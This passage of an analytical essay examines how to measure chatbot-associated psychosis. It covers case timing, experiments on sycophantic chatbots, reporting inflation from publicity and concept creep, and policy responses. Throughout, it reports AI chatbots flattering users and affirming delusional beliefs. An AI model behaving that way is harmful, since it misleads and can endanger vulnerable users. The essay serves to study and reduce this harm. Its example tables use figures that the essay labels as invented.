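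Researchers have pointed to two coincidences in timing between reported harms and changes to ChatGPT. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* connects this timing with the model's documented sycophancy. In the Human Line reports, most of the 86 start dates given for the harm fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update and ChatGPT began to remember things across conversations.

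The Vanderbilt coincidence is weak evidence that GPT-4o caused the harm. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the other patients may never have used GPT-4o. As evidence that the model was sycophantic, the study cites OpenAI's statement about an update released in April 2025, almost a year after the model. GPT-4o did badly in later tests with delusional users, but by then patients could have been using any of several models. The study also states that its design can't establish causation.

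The Human Line dates are more suggestive, but they have other explanations. ChatGPT was growing quickly, and the first big press stories appeared in the same months. The survey ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and someone who fell ill shortly before it opened was probably more likely to answer than someone who had recovered a year earlier. People who fell ill in January had only a few weeks to answer. These effects would create a cluster in mid-2025 even if cases had actually been rising steadily.

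More exact dates would help separate the effect of the flattering update from that of growing use. The update was available for less than a week, so if it caused many episodes, cases should rise sharply in late April and early May and then fall. Growing use would produce a gradual rise and no fall. A chart that groups cases by quarter can't show the difference, and 28 cases spread over more than three years are too few to show it.

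Companies could run a much better test by releasing a model to different users at different times and publishing the results for each group. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two large groups, then gives the first group a new model on 1 March and the second group the same model on 1 April. The invented figures below are users per 100,000 who show possible signs of psychosis in an average week.

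| Group | February, old model for both | March, new model for the first group only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model on 1 March | 70 | 84 | +14 |
| New model on 1 April | 68 | 72 | +4 |

The second group's rise of 4 reflects everything that affected both groups in March, such as a frightening news story. Subtracting it from 14 leaves a rise of 10 per 100,000 that is probably due to the new model. A similar rise in the second group in April would make this explanation more convincing. If a company gives the new model to paying customers first instead of choosing at random, the groups may already differ, but comparing their changes removes any difference that stays constant.

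In April 2025 OpenAI released the update to everyone within about a day, which left almost no time for such a comparison. Even with a slower release, measuring illness only from chats could mislead the company. A more agreeable model might encourage people to describe delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so the number of flagged users would rise even if nobody was more ill. Hospital records, linked to chatbot use with the users' consent, would avoid this problem.

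### Randomised experiments

Researchers can deal with both confounding and reverse causation by assigning people to different chatbots at random, because the groups will then, on average, be equally tired, lonely and prone to psychosis. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke long delusional episodes for research, so experimenters have instead studied how sycophantic chatbots affect ordinary people's attitudes.

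*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

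After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 0.5 points. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Believing that the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no clear difference. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

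These are large effects for one conversation, but flattery may not explain the whole gap. The other chatbot criticised users' conduct, which may have made them feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral version as a limitation, and explain that users often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. It reports five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

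People who used the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to preferring its advice over that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

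People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and they were no more certain of their views after the conversations. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who had a neutral one. The results from Cheng's group would suggest otherwise, perhaps because their comparison chatbot was critical, although blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right.

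The experiments are good evidence that agreeable chatbots can change what people think and whom they want to turn to, but much weaker evidence about psychosis. Someone who feels more justified after a quarrel has not lost touch with reality and may reconsider when a friend disagrees, whereas a delusion persists despite contrary evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the chatbot's memory after every conversation, but one man in the press accounts cited by Augustin and colleagues had spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot that kept developing his ideas.

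The studies were also far too small and short to detect illness. At the average background rate of 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 1,364 people in three weeks is about 0.02. Even if the sycophantic chatbot had multiplied the risk by ten, the researchers would probably have seen none. An average effect on mostly healthy people also cannot be used to predict the effect on those at risk, who may react more strongly or differently.

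An experiment could ethically remove a suspected hazard rather than add one. For example, a company could give a randomly chosen half of a group of consenting users a chatbot that winds down long conversations late at night, then use health records to count first episodes in both halves. If lost sleep contributes to these episodes, the half with the night-time limit should have fewer. With 10 million people in each half, a limit that prevented a tenth of first episodes would reduce them from about 2,660 a year to about 2,390, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. With 100,000 in each half, the numbers would be about 27 and 24, too close to tell whether the limit had worked.

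## How a name changes the number of cases reported

The comparisons in the last two sections work only if researchers count cases the same way throughout, which becomes difficult once a harm has a well-known name. Patients mention it, doctors ask about it, and people start using the name for milder problems, so the number of reported cases can climb even if the risk to each user stays the same. The name may also make some people feel worse, in which case part of the increase is real.

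### Reporting what people have heard of

News coverage can quickly multiply reports of a harm. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* tracked reports of side effects in New Zealand after patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine switched to a generic version. Before any coverage, the national monitoring centre received about 6 reports a month. The monthly average was 25.5 after newspaper stories and 79 during the four months of television coverage.

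Between August 2018 and March 2019 the centre received 341 reports, 317 of them in the four months with television coverage. The other four months averaged 6 reports each, the same as before any coverage. Side effects of the tablets themselves would not rise and fall with television coverage, so the coverage probably caused most of the spike. We can't tell from the count whether patients reported problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves, or whether the stories led them to expect side effects and then to feel them.

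Drug safety officials sometimes prompt health professionals to report side effects in specific situations, which *Adverse drug reactions monitoring* calls "stimulated reporting." Futurism and the BBC similarly encouraged reports when they asked readers for stories about chatbots.

An official notice alone may do little to increase reporting. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) examined 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a public list for extra monitoring. Reports did not jump immediately for any of them, though the study found a gradual rise afterwards. Far fewer patients presumably read such a list than watch the evening news, which may explain why there was no immediate jump.

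The effect of publicity is harder to isolate when use is also growing. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found far more reports of hair loss with the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide after 2022 than before. The US Food and Drug Administration drew attention to hair loss in 2023, and the researchers could not rule out that media attention had produced the reports. But many more people were also taking the drugs by then.

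Chatbots have the same combination of publicity and rapid growth. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish record entries to greater awareness among staff. He told Aarhus University that he welcomes this awareness and wants health professionals to discuss chatbot use with their patients. If they do, the number of entries will rise again, whether or not more patients are becoming ill.

### A wider definition

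The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of ideas about harm, such as trauma, bullying and mental disorder. *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) describes two kinds. Vertical creep adds milder cases, as when people count prolonged grief as depression. Horizontal creep adds different kinds of experience, as when people count emotional neglect as trauma.

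The same survey interviews can yield a rate of mental health problems of about 1% or 25%, depending on how broadly the term is defined. *Revisiting the one in four* (Bebbington and McManus, 2019) uses English survey data to examine what is included in the common claim that one in four people has a mental health problem. Psychosis affected about 1% of people. Severe cases of common disorders such as depression added about 8%, and including less severe cases brought the total to about one in six. Reaching one in four required counting several further disorders.

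The meaning of "AI psychosis" seems to be widening in two ways. Some people use it as slang for ordinary heavy AI use, as Au Yeung and colleagues describe, which extends it to milder cases (vertical creep). Others apply it to a chatbot's own errors, which extends it to a different kind of problem (horizontal creep). This has little effect on studies in which clinicians apply a written definition, but it matters much more in a survey that asks people whether they know anyone with "AI psychosis". By 2028, someone might answer yes because a colleague talks to Claude all day.

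What counts as a delusion can also change while the definition's wording stays the same, because the ICD's test depends on what is normal in the person's culture. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. A rater who treated that belief as a sign of delusion in 2023 might reasonably hesitate to do so now, so the number of cases could fall even if people's beliefs became no healthier.

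In Haslam and Tse (2025), *Public awareness of mental illness*, people with broad concepts of mental illness were more likely to diagnose themselves than equally distressed people with narrow concepts. The breadth of people's concepts had almost no correlation with their knowledge of mental health.

### Reinterpreting ordinary distress

In 2023 the Oxford psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness of mental health might be increasing the number of problems people report, which they called the prevalence inflation hypothesis. *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* (Andrews and Foulkes, 2026) restates the hypothesis and describes two ways this could happen. Awareness may help people recognise symptoms they had been under-reporting, or lead them to see mild distress as a symptom. Sandra and Inzlicht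 describe a further step, in which someone who decides that ordinary nervousness is an anxiety disorder begins to avoid stressful situations and becomes more anxious as a result.

Andrews and Foulkes emphasise that this is still a hypothesis and that their original evidence for it was indirect. Researchers have since run some direct tests. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to group workshops. One group learned about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), another learned about sleep and dreams, and a third had the ADHD workshop plus a short lesson on how expectations can lead people to misread normal experiences. Everyone rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who chose 3 or higher.

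| Workshop | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD and lesson on expectations | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep and dreams | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Half an hour of information roughly doubled the share of participants who thought they might have ADHD, and most of the increase remained a week later. Their overall symptom scores did not change, so they had apparently reinterpreted what they already felt.

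The effect is less dramatic than it looks, because 3 is the middle of the scale and some of these people had probably gone from disagreeing with the statement to being unsure. The ADHD workshop also ended with participants writing about whether any symptoms they recognised might mean they had ADHD, which few ordinary awareness campaigns would include. A few participants may have been right that they had ADHD, since the study admitted people who scored up to 17 on a screening test where 14 indicates risk. But those with more symptoms at the start were no more likely to change their answers, so this probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

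*The impact of mental health-related social media posts* (2026) reports two experiments with 271 and 611 people in the UK aged 18 to 24. Participants saw Instagram posts from either mental health charities or cycling charities. Those who saw the mental health posts reported slightly more anxiety and had broader ideas of what counts as a disorder. They also scored higher on trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious. A few posts can hardly have changed that tendency, so at least part of the effect was probably a change in how people described themselves.

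An earlier study, *Effect of community members' willingness to disclose a mental disorder* (Jorm, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2019), found no such effect on symptoms. It used two randomised trials of mental health training, one with 1,643 Australian school students and the other with 608 public servants. The training made people more willing to tell others about a mental disorder, but this did not raise their scores on a symptom questionnaire a year later.

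These results may fit together because learning about a disorder can change whether people apply its name to themselves, but has little or no effect on how they answer questions about specific symptoms. In *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues (2026) also conclude that awareness material can change self-diagnosis, with effects that depend on the person and the message. The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness* cautions that many of the studies in their review were small or low-quality, or may have led participants to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

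This is a bigger problem for "AI addiction" than for "AI psychosis". Nearly all the figures for AI addiction come from self-reports. A student who has just watched a video about the signs of ChatGPT addiction may decide that using ChatGPT every evening counts as failing to cut down. By contrast, doctors had diagnosed the Vanderbilt patients with psychotic disorders. Jorm and colleagues warn, though, that their result might not hold for more stigmatised symptoms, such as disordered thinking.

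### Expecting to become ill

A nocebo effect is the reverse of a placebo effect: a person feels worse because they expect harm. For example, some people attribute headaches and tiredness to "wind turbine syndrome", a condition that Sandra and Inzlicht describe as scientifically unfounded. They cite an experiment by Fiona Crichton and Keith Petrie in which people reported worse symptoms after learning about the syndrome and then hearing sham turbine noise. Other researchers have had similar results with people who expected to be sensitive to electromagnetic fields. Teaching people about nocebo effects can reduce the symptoms they report, according to Sandra and colleagues.

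These experiments show that expectation alone can produce symptoms, but not that it explains every complaint from people who live near turbines. Noise at night could keep a resident awake and lead to headaches even if they had never heard of the syndrome. The number of complaints can't settle the matter either. If complaints increased after a campaign against turbines that had been running for years, publicity would probably be the reason, but the campaign might only have shown residents who already slept badly where to complain. It would help to compare places with equally loud turbines but different amounts of publicity, and to measure people's sleep as well as their complaints.

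Nocebo effects seem more likely to contribute to "AI addiction" than to "AI psychosis". People who expect to feel restless without a chatbot may well feel restless. It is much harder to see how expecting delusions would convince someone that ChatGPT is divine, and reading about such cases might make users more cautious instead. The experiments here involve headaches, tiredness and low mood, not psychosis.

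The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process that he called looping effects. People who are classified come to see themselves differently and may act differently. Their new behaviour then changes what others take the classification to mean.

Suppose a woman recovering from mania reads about "AI psychosis" and decides that her long evenings with a chatbot started her illness. She joins a support group and tells her story to a journalist. Other people with mania recognise themselves in it, and researchers widen their description of the condition to include them. She may be right about the cause, but the next set of cases will resemble hers partly because of her story. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility that heavy media coverage strengthens such effects, and that some people even learn the label from a chatbot. This would be difficult to test because the patients and the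 definition change together.

### Repetition strain injury in Australia

In the early 1980s, large numbers of Australian workers began to report pain and weakness in their arms, necks and shoulders. The most publicised cases were among keyboard workers. According to Michael Patkin, a third of typists at Telecom, the national telephone company, complained of such symptoms within five years. Doctors, unions and newspapers called the problem repetition strain injury, or RSI. Reports peaked in 1985 and then declined.

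Bammer and Martin (1988) reviewed the medical dispute that followed. The standard view was that rapid or forceful movements, or holding the same position for too long, had damaged people's muscles, tendons or nerves. Critics offered four main alternatives. Workers might be faking their symptoms, or unconsciously prolonging a minor injury because they might be compensated for it. Their pain might also be an expression of psychological conflict, or normal tiredness that people had previously put up with in silence.

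Supporters of the standard view also thought awareness had increased the number of reports. One of them, Ferguson, first argued that the public had simply noticed an old problem, though he later partly changed his mind. Another, Stone, attributed the increase to awareness combined with faster, less varied work and high unemployment, which made it harder for people to leave a job that caused them pain.

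*Repetition Strain Injury in Australia* (Bammer and Martin, 1992) explains how the name RSI spread. A single term for many kinds of arm pain made it easier for doctors in different places to think they were seeing the same thing. Unions publicised the term and supported legal claims, women's health groups encouraged people to come forward, and workers' compensation gave workers a reason to report their pain officially. Workers who saw colleagues report RSI paid more attention to their own arms.

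The critics pointed out that doctors often found no physical signs of injury and that other countries did not seem to have an epidemic. The Conversation's *Repetitive strain injury* adds that RSI was no more common among people who worked longer hours and much less common among people satisfied with their jobs. It infers that the number of keystrokes made no apparent difference.

That inference is weak, because a part-time typist may press more keys in a week than a full-time manager. Satisfied workers may also have had more varied tasks and more control over their breaks. Bammer and Martin note that doctors usually accept migraine without physical signs too. They also mention a pilot study that found similar problems among office workers in seven countries, though some evidence suggested that RSI was more common in Australia. Their main reply is that the alternative explanations fail the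 critics' own tests, since nobody can point to a physical sign of "compensation neurosis" either.

The decline is as hard to interpret as the rise. Reports may have fallen because newspapers lost interest, but employers had also introduced better furniture and rest breaks, some states had restricted claims, and workers may have feared that others would think they were faking. The authorities also stopped routinely publishing the number of cases, which made the problem less visible even if people's arms were no better. *Repetitive strain injuries* (2004) concludes that no single cause of the epidemic stood out as compelling.

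The dispute combined the question of why claims rose with the question of whether the pain came from physical injury. Publicity and compensation almost certainly contributed to the rise, but that doesn't tell us the cause of the pain, because a typist with a damaged tendon and one with ordinary tiredness would both have been more likely to make a claim in 1985 than in 1979. Similarly, evidence that news stories have increased reports of "AI psychosis" would not show that chatbots are harmless.

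### Taking a rising count apart

For cases in medical records, a simple formula separates the influences:

recorded cases = users × risk × chance of being asked × chance of being recorded

Here, users are the patients who use chatbots, and risk is the share of them who have AI-associated psychosis in a given year. The last two terms are the chance that a doctor asks an affected patient about chatbots and the chance that the doctor then writes down the answer. In this invented example, the number of users doubles and doctors ask three times as often.

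| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who use chatbots | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Risk | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Patients with AI-associated psychosis | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of being asked | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of being recorded, if asked | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded cases | 8 | 48 |

The count rises sixfold, although the risk to each user stays the same. The number of ill patients doubles because more people use chatbots, and the rest of the increase comes from doctors asking questions.

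Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. If recorded cases had risen ninefold, dividing by the sixfold increase would give a 1.5-fold rise in risk. But researchers need to know how much more often doctors ask. If doctors asked twice as often as before, the risk would have risen 2.25-fold, and if they asked five times as often, the risk would have fallen by a tenth.

The mechanisms above affect different parts of this calculation. Publicity mainly makes it more likely that people are asked about the harm and that their cases are recorded. A wider definition raises the apparent risk by counting more people as cases, and people who reinterpret ordinary distress may add cases that a careful clinician would reject. A nocebo effect raises the actual risk.

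Publicity can make a count more accurate while also exaggerating how fast a problem is growing. In the example, doctors recorded 8 of 100 cases in the first year and 48 of 200 in the later one. The later count is a better estimate of how many patients were ill, but comparing the two would suggest a sixfold increase when cases had only doubled. The same could be true of the rise in the Danish records.

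### Checking whether the risk has risen

The simplest precaution is to keep one definition over time. Bebbington and McManus applied the same categories to English surveys from 2000, 2007 and 2014 and found very stable rates. Researchers studying AI-associated psychosis could publish a count every year using their original definition. If they later adopt a better definition, they could report both counts.

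Raters can still become more or less strict without noticing. To check for this, researchers could mix notes from 2023 with notes from 2026, remove the dates and the names of chatbot models, and have raters judge them all again. If the raters found many more cases in the 2023 notes than the original researchers had, standards would have changed. Rejudging the notes can't recover chatbot use that nobody wrote down in 2023.

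Researchers can also count a similar condition that has had no publicity, such as delusions about television. If recorded delusions about television and about AI both doubled, the reason might be that the hospital had more patients or kept more detailed notes. If only the AI cases doubled, those explanations would be less likely, but researchers would still have to separate a real increase from the effect of news about AI.

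Researchers need to know how often clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. A hospital could add a field to its records with three options: did not ask, asked and the patient does not use chatbots, or asked and the patient does. Researchers could then divide the number of cases by the number of chatbot users whom clinicians had asked. In the example above, the rate is 0.16% in both years (8 in 5,000 in the first and 48 in 30,000 in the later one), so the apparent sixfold rise disappears.

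Older records have no such field, but notes about harmless chatbot use are a rough substitute, and both the Danish and the Vanderbilt researchers found some. If mentions of harmful and harmless use increased at about the same rate, the most likely reason would be that doctors were asking more questions. The comparison would fail if news stories had led doctors to record delusions about ChatGPT but not requests for recipes.

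## What to say and do before good measurements exist

A name can change the number of reported cases, so researchers might prefer to wait for good measurements before naming a harm. For AI-associated psychosis, those measurements could take years, and patients, companies and officials can't put off every decision until then.

### Naming early or waiting

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a reason to name an experience early in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016). Every society has a stock of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect strangers to understand. Groups with little power contribute less to this stock, so their members are more likely to have experiences they can't explain to an employer, a police officer or a jury. Fricker calls this hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice.

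Her main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because of her boss's persistent sexual advances. As Falbo (2022) recounts in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, Wood applied for unemployment insurance but had no words for what had happened. She wrote that she had left for "personal reasons", and her claim failed. In 1975 she told a women's group about it and learned that every member had had a similar experience. The group planned a public meeting, needed a name to advertise it, and chose "sexual harassment". The name helped to collect reports, as "AI psychosis" did fifty years later.

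Fricker's other example is Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Joe understands that a stranger is stalking him, but the police form has no box for it. The family of someone who became deluded while using a chatbot may be in a similar position if the hospital's records have no place to note chatbot use.

"AI psychosis" differs from these cases. Wood knew what her boss had done, so the name only had to describe it. Someone who becomes psychotic while using a chatbot can describe the conversations, but can't tell from experience alone whether they caused the illness. Fricker's argument therefore supports naming the experience, but not including a cause in the name.

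Falbo adds that people can also suffer this kind of injustice when they have too many concepts, because a misleading one can crowd out a better one. For example, people who picture rapists as sinister strangers may resist calling a popular student athlete a rapist. The concept of excited delirium similarly drew attention away from police restraint.

Au Yeung and colleagues worry that "AI psychosis" is stigmatising. A patient might hide chatbot use from a doctor to avoid the label. But patients without the label would still face the stigma of psychosis, and they might not learn that other people had had the same experience. Doctors can also ask patients about chatbots without telling them they have "AI psychosis".

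Another objection is that the name contains an unproven causal claim. Writing "AI-associated psychosis" removes the claim, but many readers will probably not notice the difference, so anyone who reports a finding should also say in a separate sentence what is known about the cause.

The name may also draw attention away from other harms. If a chatbot tells someone with an eating disorder that their distorted beliefs about their weight are right, a doctor looking only for psychosis may miss it. Researchers can avoid this by collecting a wider range of cases than the name covers. The Danish study did so, and it would have left out 27 of its 38 patients if it had counted only worsened delusions.

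The most serious objection is that categories are hard to withdraw. The label "excited delirium" stayed in use for about forty years after the Miami case. The best protection is to decide in advance what evidence would justify dropping a label. This matters most for official categories, since nobody can withdraw a phrase from newspapers.

It seems better to use a provisional, descriptive name early and wait for stronger evidence before writing that name into laws or diagnostic manuals.

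### How to report an early finding

A report of an early finding should state five things:

- **Definition:** what counted as a case, and who decided.
- **Numerator:** how many cases there were.
- **Denominator:** how many people or conversations the researchers examined.
- **Period:** the dates the count covers.
- **Causal status:** whether anyone has tested if the technology caused the harm, and how.

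An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows how omitting basic details can mislead readers. The AI-generated summary in *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* begins with a study of 54,000 Danish patients, which it says "found that AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, can worsen symptoms like delusions". The 54,000 is the denominator, and most of those patients' notes did not mention chatbots, but a reader could easily think that 54,000 chatbot users took part or that most of them got worse. The summary omits the numerator and the period, and it presents a possible cause as a finding.

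A version that follows the rules would be:

Researchers searched notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 about nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, including 11 with worsened delusions. The study did not test whether chatbots caused the harm, and doctors did not routinely ask about chatbot use.

If there is room only for a headline, "Danish notes suggest possible chatbot harm in 38 of 54,000 psychiatric patients" would do.

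Researchers make similar mistakes. The Danish preprint described "potentially harmful" consequences, but *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) refers to 38 patients with "documented harmful impacts". *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* calls its 0.013% prevalence "conditional on" a diagnosis of psychosis, but its denominator is all mental health patients.

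### When to act before there is proof

Officials have often acted on incomplete evidence, as CDC did with tampons and New York's health department did with vitamin E acetate. Whether this is sensible depends on how strong the evidence is, how harmful it would be to act unnecessarily, and how harmful it would be to fail to act.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a safeguard for a chatbot costs $20 million a year. It would avert 2,000 episodes of psychosis a year if the chatbot causes psychosis, and none if it doesn't. The company values each averted episode at $100,000, to cover treatment, lost earnings and suffering.

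If the harm is causal, the benefit is 2,000 × $100,000 = $200 million a year. The company does not know whether it is causal, so it multiplies the benefit by the probability that it is:

expected benefit = probability of causation × $200 million

The safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its $20 million cost when the probability that the chatbot is harmful is above 10%. At 5%, the expected benefit is $10 million, and the company should not adopt the safeguard. At 30%, it is $60 million, so the company should adopt the safeguard even though the chatbot is probably harmless. Two advisers who put the probability at 20% and 80% should both recommend adopting it, despite disagreeing about the science.

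The answer is sensitive to the other numbers. If the company valued an episode at only $20,000, the threshold would be 50%.

**Side effects** raise the threshold. If the safeguard also interrupted useful conversations, and this cost users the equivalent of $30 million a year, the total cost would be $50 million and the threshold 25%. Side effects can be hard to foresee. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found about 8,500 Reddit posts about grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or discontinued. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Companies can test for some side effects beforehand. When OpenAI later developed a feature for recognising risks that emerge over time, it also tested the feature in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful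 preference between replies with and without it.

Reversibility matters when better evidence is coming. Suppose a study will settle in a year whether the AI causes the harm. If the company can drop the safeguard at any time, acting now risks only one year's cost, and the threshold remains 10%.

Now suppose the company has to commit itself for ten years, at a total cost of $200 million. The benefit over ten years would be $2,000 million if the harm is causal. If the company waits for the study and acts only if the harm proves to be causal, it gets nine years of benefit at $180 million a year after costs, or $1,620 million. The expected gains, in millions of dollars, are:

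- **act now:** (probability × 2,000) − 200
- **wait a year:** probability × 1,620

Acting now and waiting are worth the same at a probability of about 53%. At 30%, acting now is worth $400 million and waiting is worth $486 million, so the company should wait. But waiting has this value only if someone is doing the study. If no better evidence is coming, the threshold for acting falls back to 10%.

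A company may be able to both act and learn by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen groups at different times, as it could with a new model.

### What companies and officials have done

Most of the safeguards OpenAI announced in October 2025 are easy to reverse. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to train ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs. It also redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and added reminders to take breaks.

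OpenAI published three measures of the model's replies in conversations about serious mental health problems:

| Comparison | Conversations | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5 with the August version | Recent real use | 65% |
| Updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Difficult cases | 39% |
| Updated GPT-5 with the previous GPT-5, scored automatically | More than 1,000 difficult tests | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |

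The three results differ partly because they come from different conversations, different raters and, in one case, a comparison with a different older model. Across all the topics they rated, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The results are good evidence that the model's replies improved by OpenAI's own standards, but they measure a hazard and can't show whether fewer users became ill. OpenAI also promised to include psychosis, mania and emotional reliance in its standard tests of future models. If it keeps some of the test conversations and scoring rules the same, outsiders could track the hazard from one model to the next.

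In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 AI companies about harmful chatbot conversations. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, they asked the companies for safety tests, recall procedures, clear warnings and a commitment to changes by 16 January 2026. They did not wait for an estimate of how common the harm was. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) says they relied on existing laws, including those on defective products and deceptive business practices.

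Several of their requests would help researchers, including independent audits, published safety tests and, according to 9to5Mac, public logs of incidents. But the letter is about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which are things a chatbot writes, so a log of them would count hazards rather than ill people. Logs from the 13 companies would be comparable only if every company used the same definition.

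MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the attorneys general also wanted companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify" users who had seen harmful outputs. Researchers could invite these users to join a follow-up study, along with similar users who had not seen such outputs. The notice itself might lead people to report more symptoms, and the study would need to account for this.

State legislators introduced around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

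### Clinics, registries and the Yellow Card scheme

Having doctors routinely ask patients about chatbot use is probably the cheapest way to get better data. Au Yeung's technological history covers most of what they need to ask. Olisaeloka and colleagues would add how much patients trust the chatbot and whether they use it most when they are sleepless, intoxicated or under acute stress. The answers could help separate the effects of chatbots from those of lost sleep or drugs, especially if doctors record dates.

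Doctors should ask every psychiatric patient these questions, including those who never mention AI, so that researchers have a comparison group. The questions can also help with treatment right away. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that some patients could agree to a plan that restricts their access to chatbots while they are acutely psychotic.

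A registry is an ongoing list of patients who meet a case definition, with information about what happens to them. Au Yeung and colleagues want registries for AI-associated psychosis, which could show how many patients recover and how many later develop schizophrenia. They also point out that most published cases come from rich, English-speaking countries, so a registry should include clinics elsewhere. A registry can be used to estimate incidence only if it includes nearly all the cases in a known population. It can't establish causation without a comparison group, which is why Au Yeung and colleagues also recommend long-term studies.

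Another proposal is to adapt the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The scheme already has a reporting service for software and AI, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The agency has also edited the website to clarify that people can report problems with digital mental health products (MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*). MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* describes possible harms, including chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions.

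Most people with AI-associated psychosis were using general chatbots, not medical ones. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* directs people to the MHRA's reporting scheme if a regulated product harms them, but many wellbeing products are not regulated as medical devices. In May 2026 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of British parliamentarians, heard evidence that the greatest risks come from systems that fall just outside medical device regulation. To be useful, an adapted scheme would therefore have to accept reports about any chatbot.

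People also have to know the scheme exists. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, studied awareness of it and whether it could be built into apps. A report button inside a chatbot could automatically record the date and model version, which hospital notes rarely include. It would probably also produce far more reports, so officials could not compare the number of reports from before and after the button was added.

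Yellow Card reports would still be only a signal. The form could ask whether the person had heard of "AI psychosis" before deciding to report. If nearly all the growth in reports came from people who had heard the term, publicity would be a likely explanation.

### Incident databases and Reddit posts

According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contains more than 1,600 reports, and the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to collect incidents from the news, has more than 17,000. Both can help researchers find complaints they had not thought of and see when each kind first appeared.

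Neither database is suitable for measuring how common a harm is. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, notes that no government requires people to report chatbot incidents and that most people have never heard of these databases. The entries also cover different numbers of people. The OECD counts the Danish study, which covers 38 patients, as an "incident", just as it might count a news story about one person. Ten more entries could therefore mean ten more patients, hundreds more, or ten articles about the same people.

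Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 to look for harms from AI. A language model picked out 575,000 posts that seemed to describe such harms, then sorted the harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. It didn't use an existing list, so it could find harms that experts had not named, including grief over discontinued AI companions. Reactions to changes in chatbots showed up within days, much sooner than they would in a medical journal.

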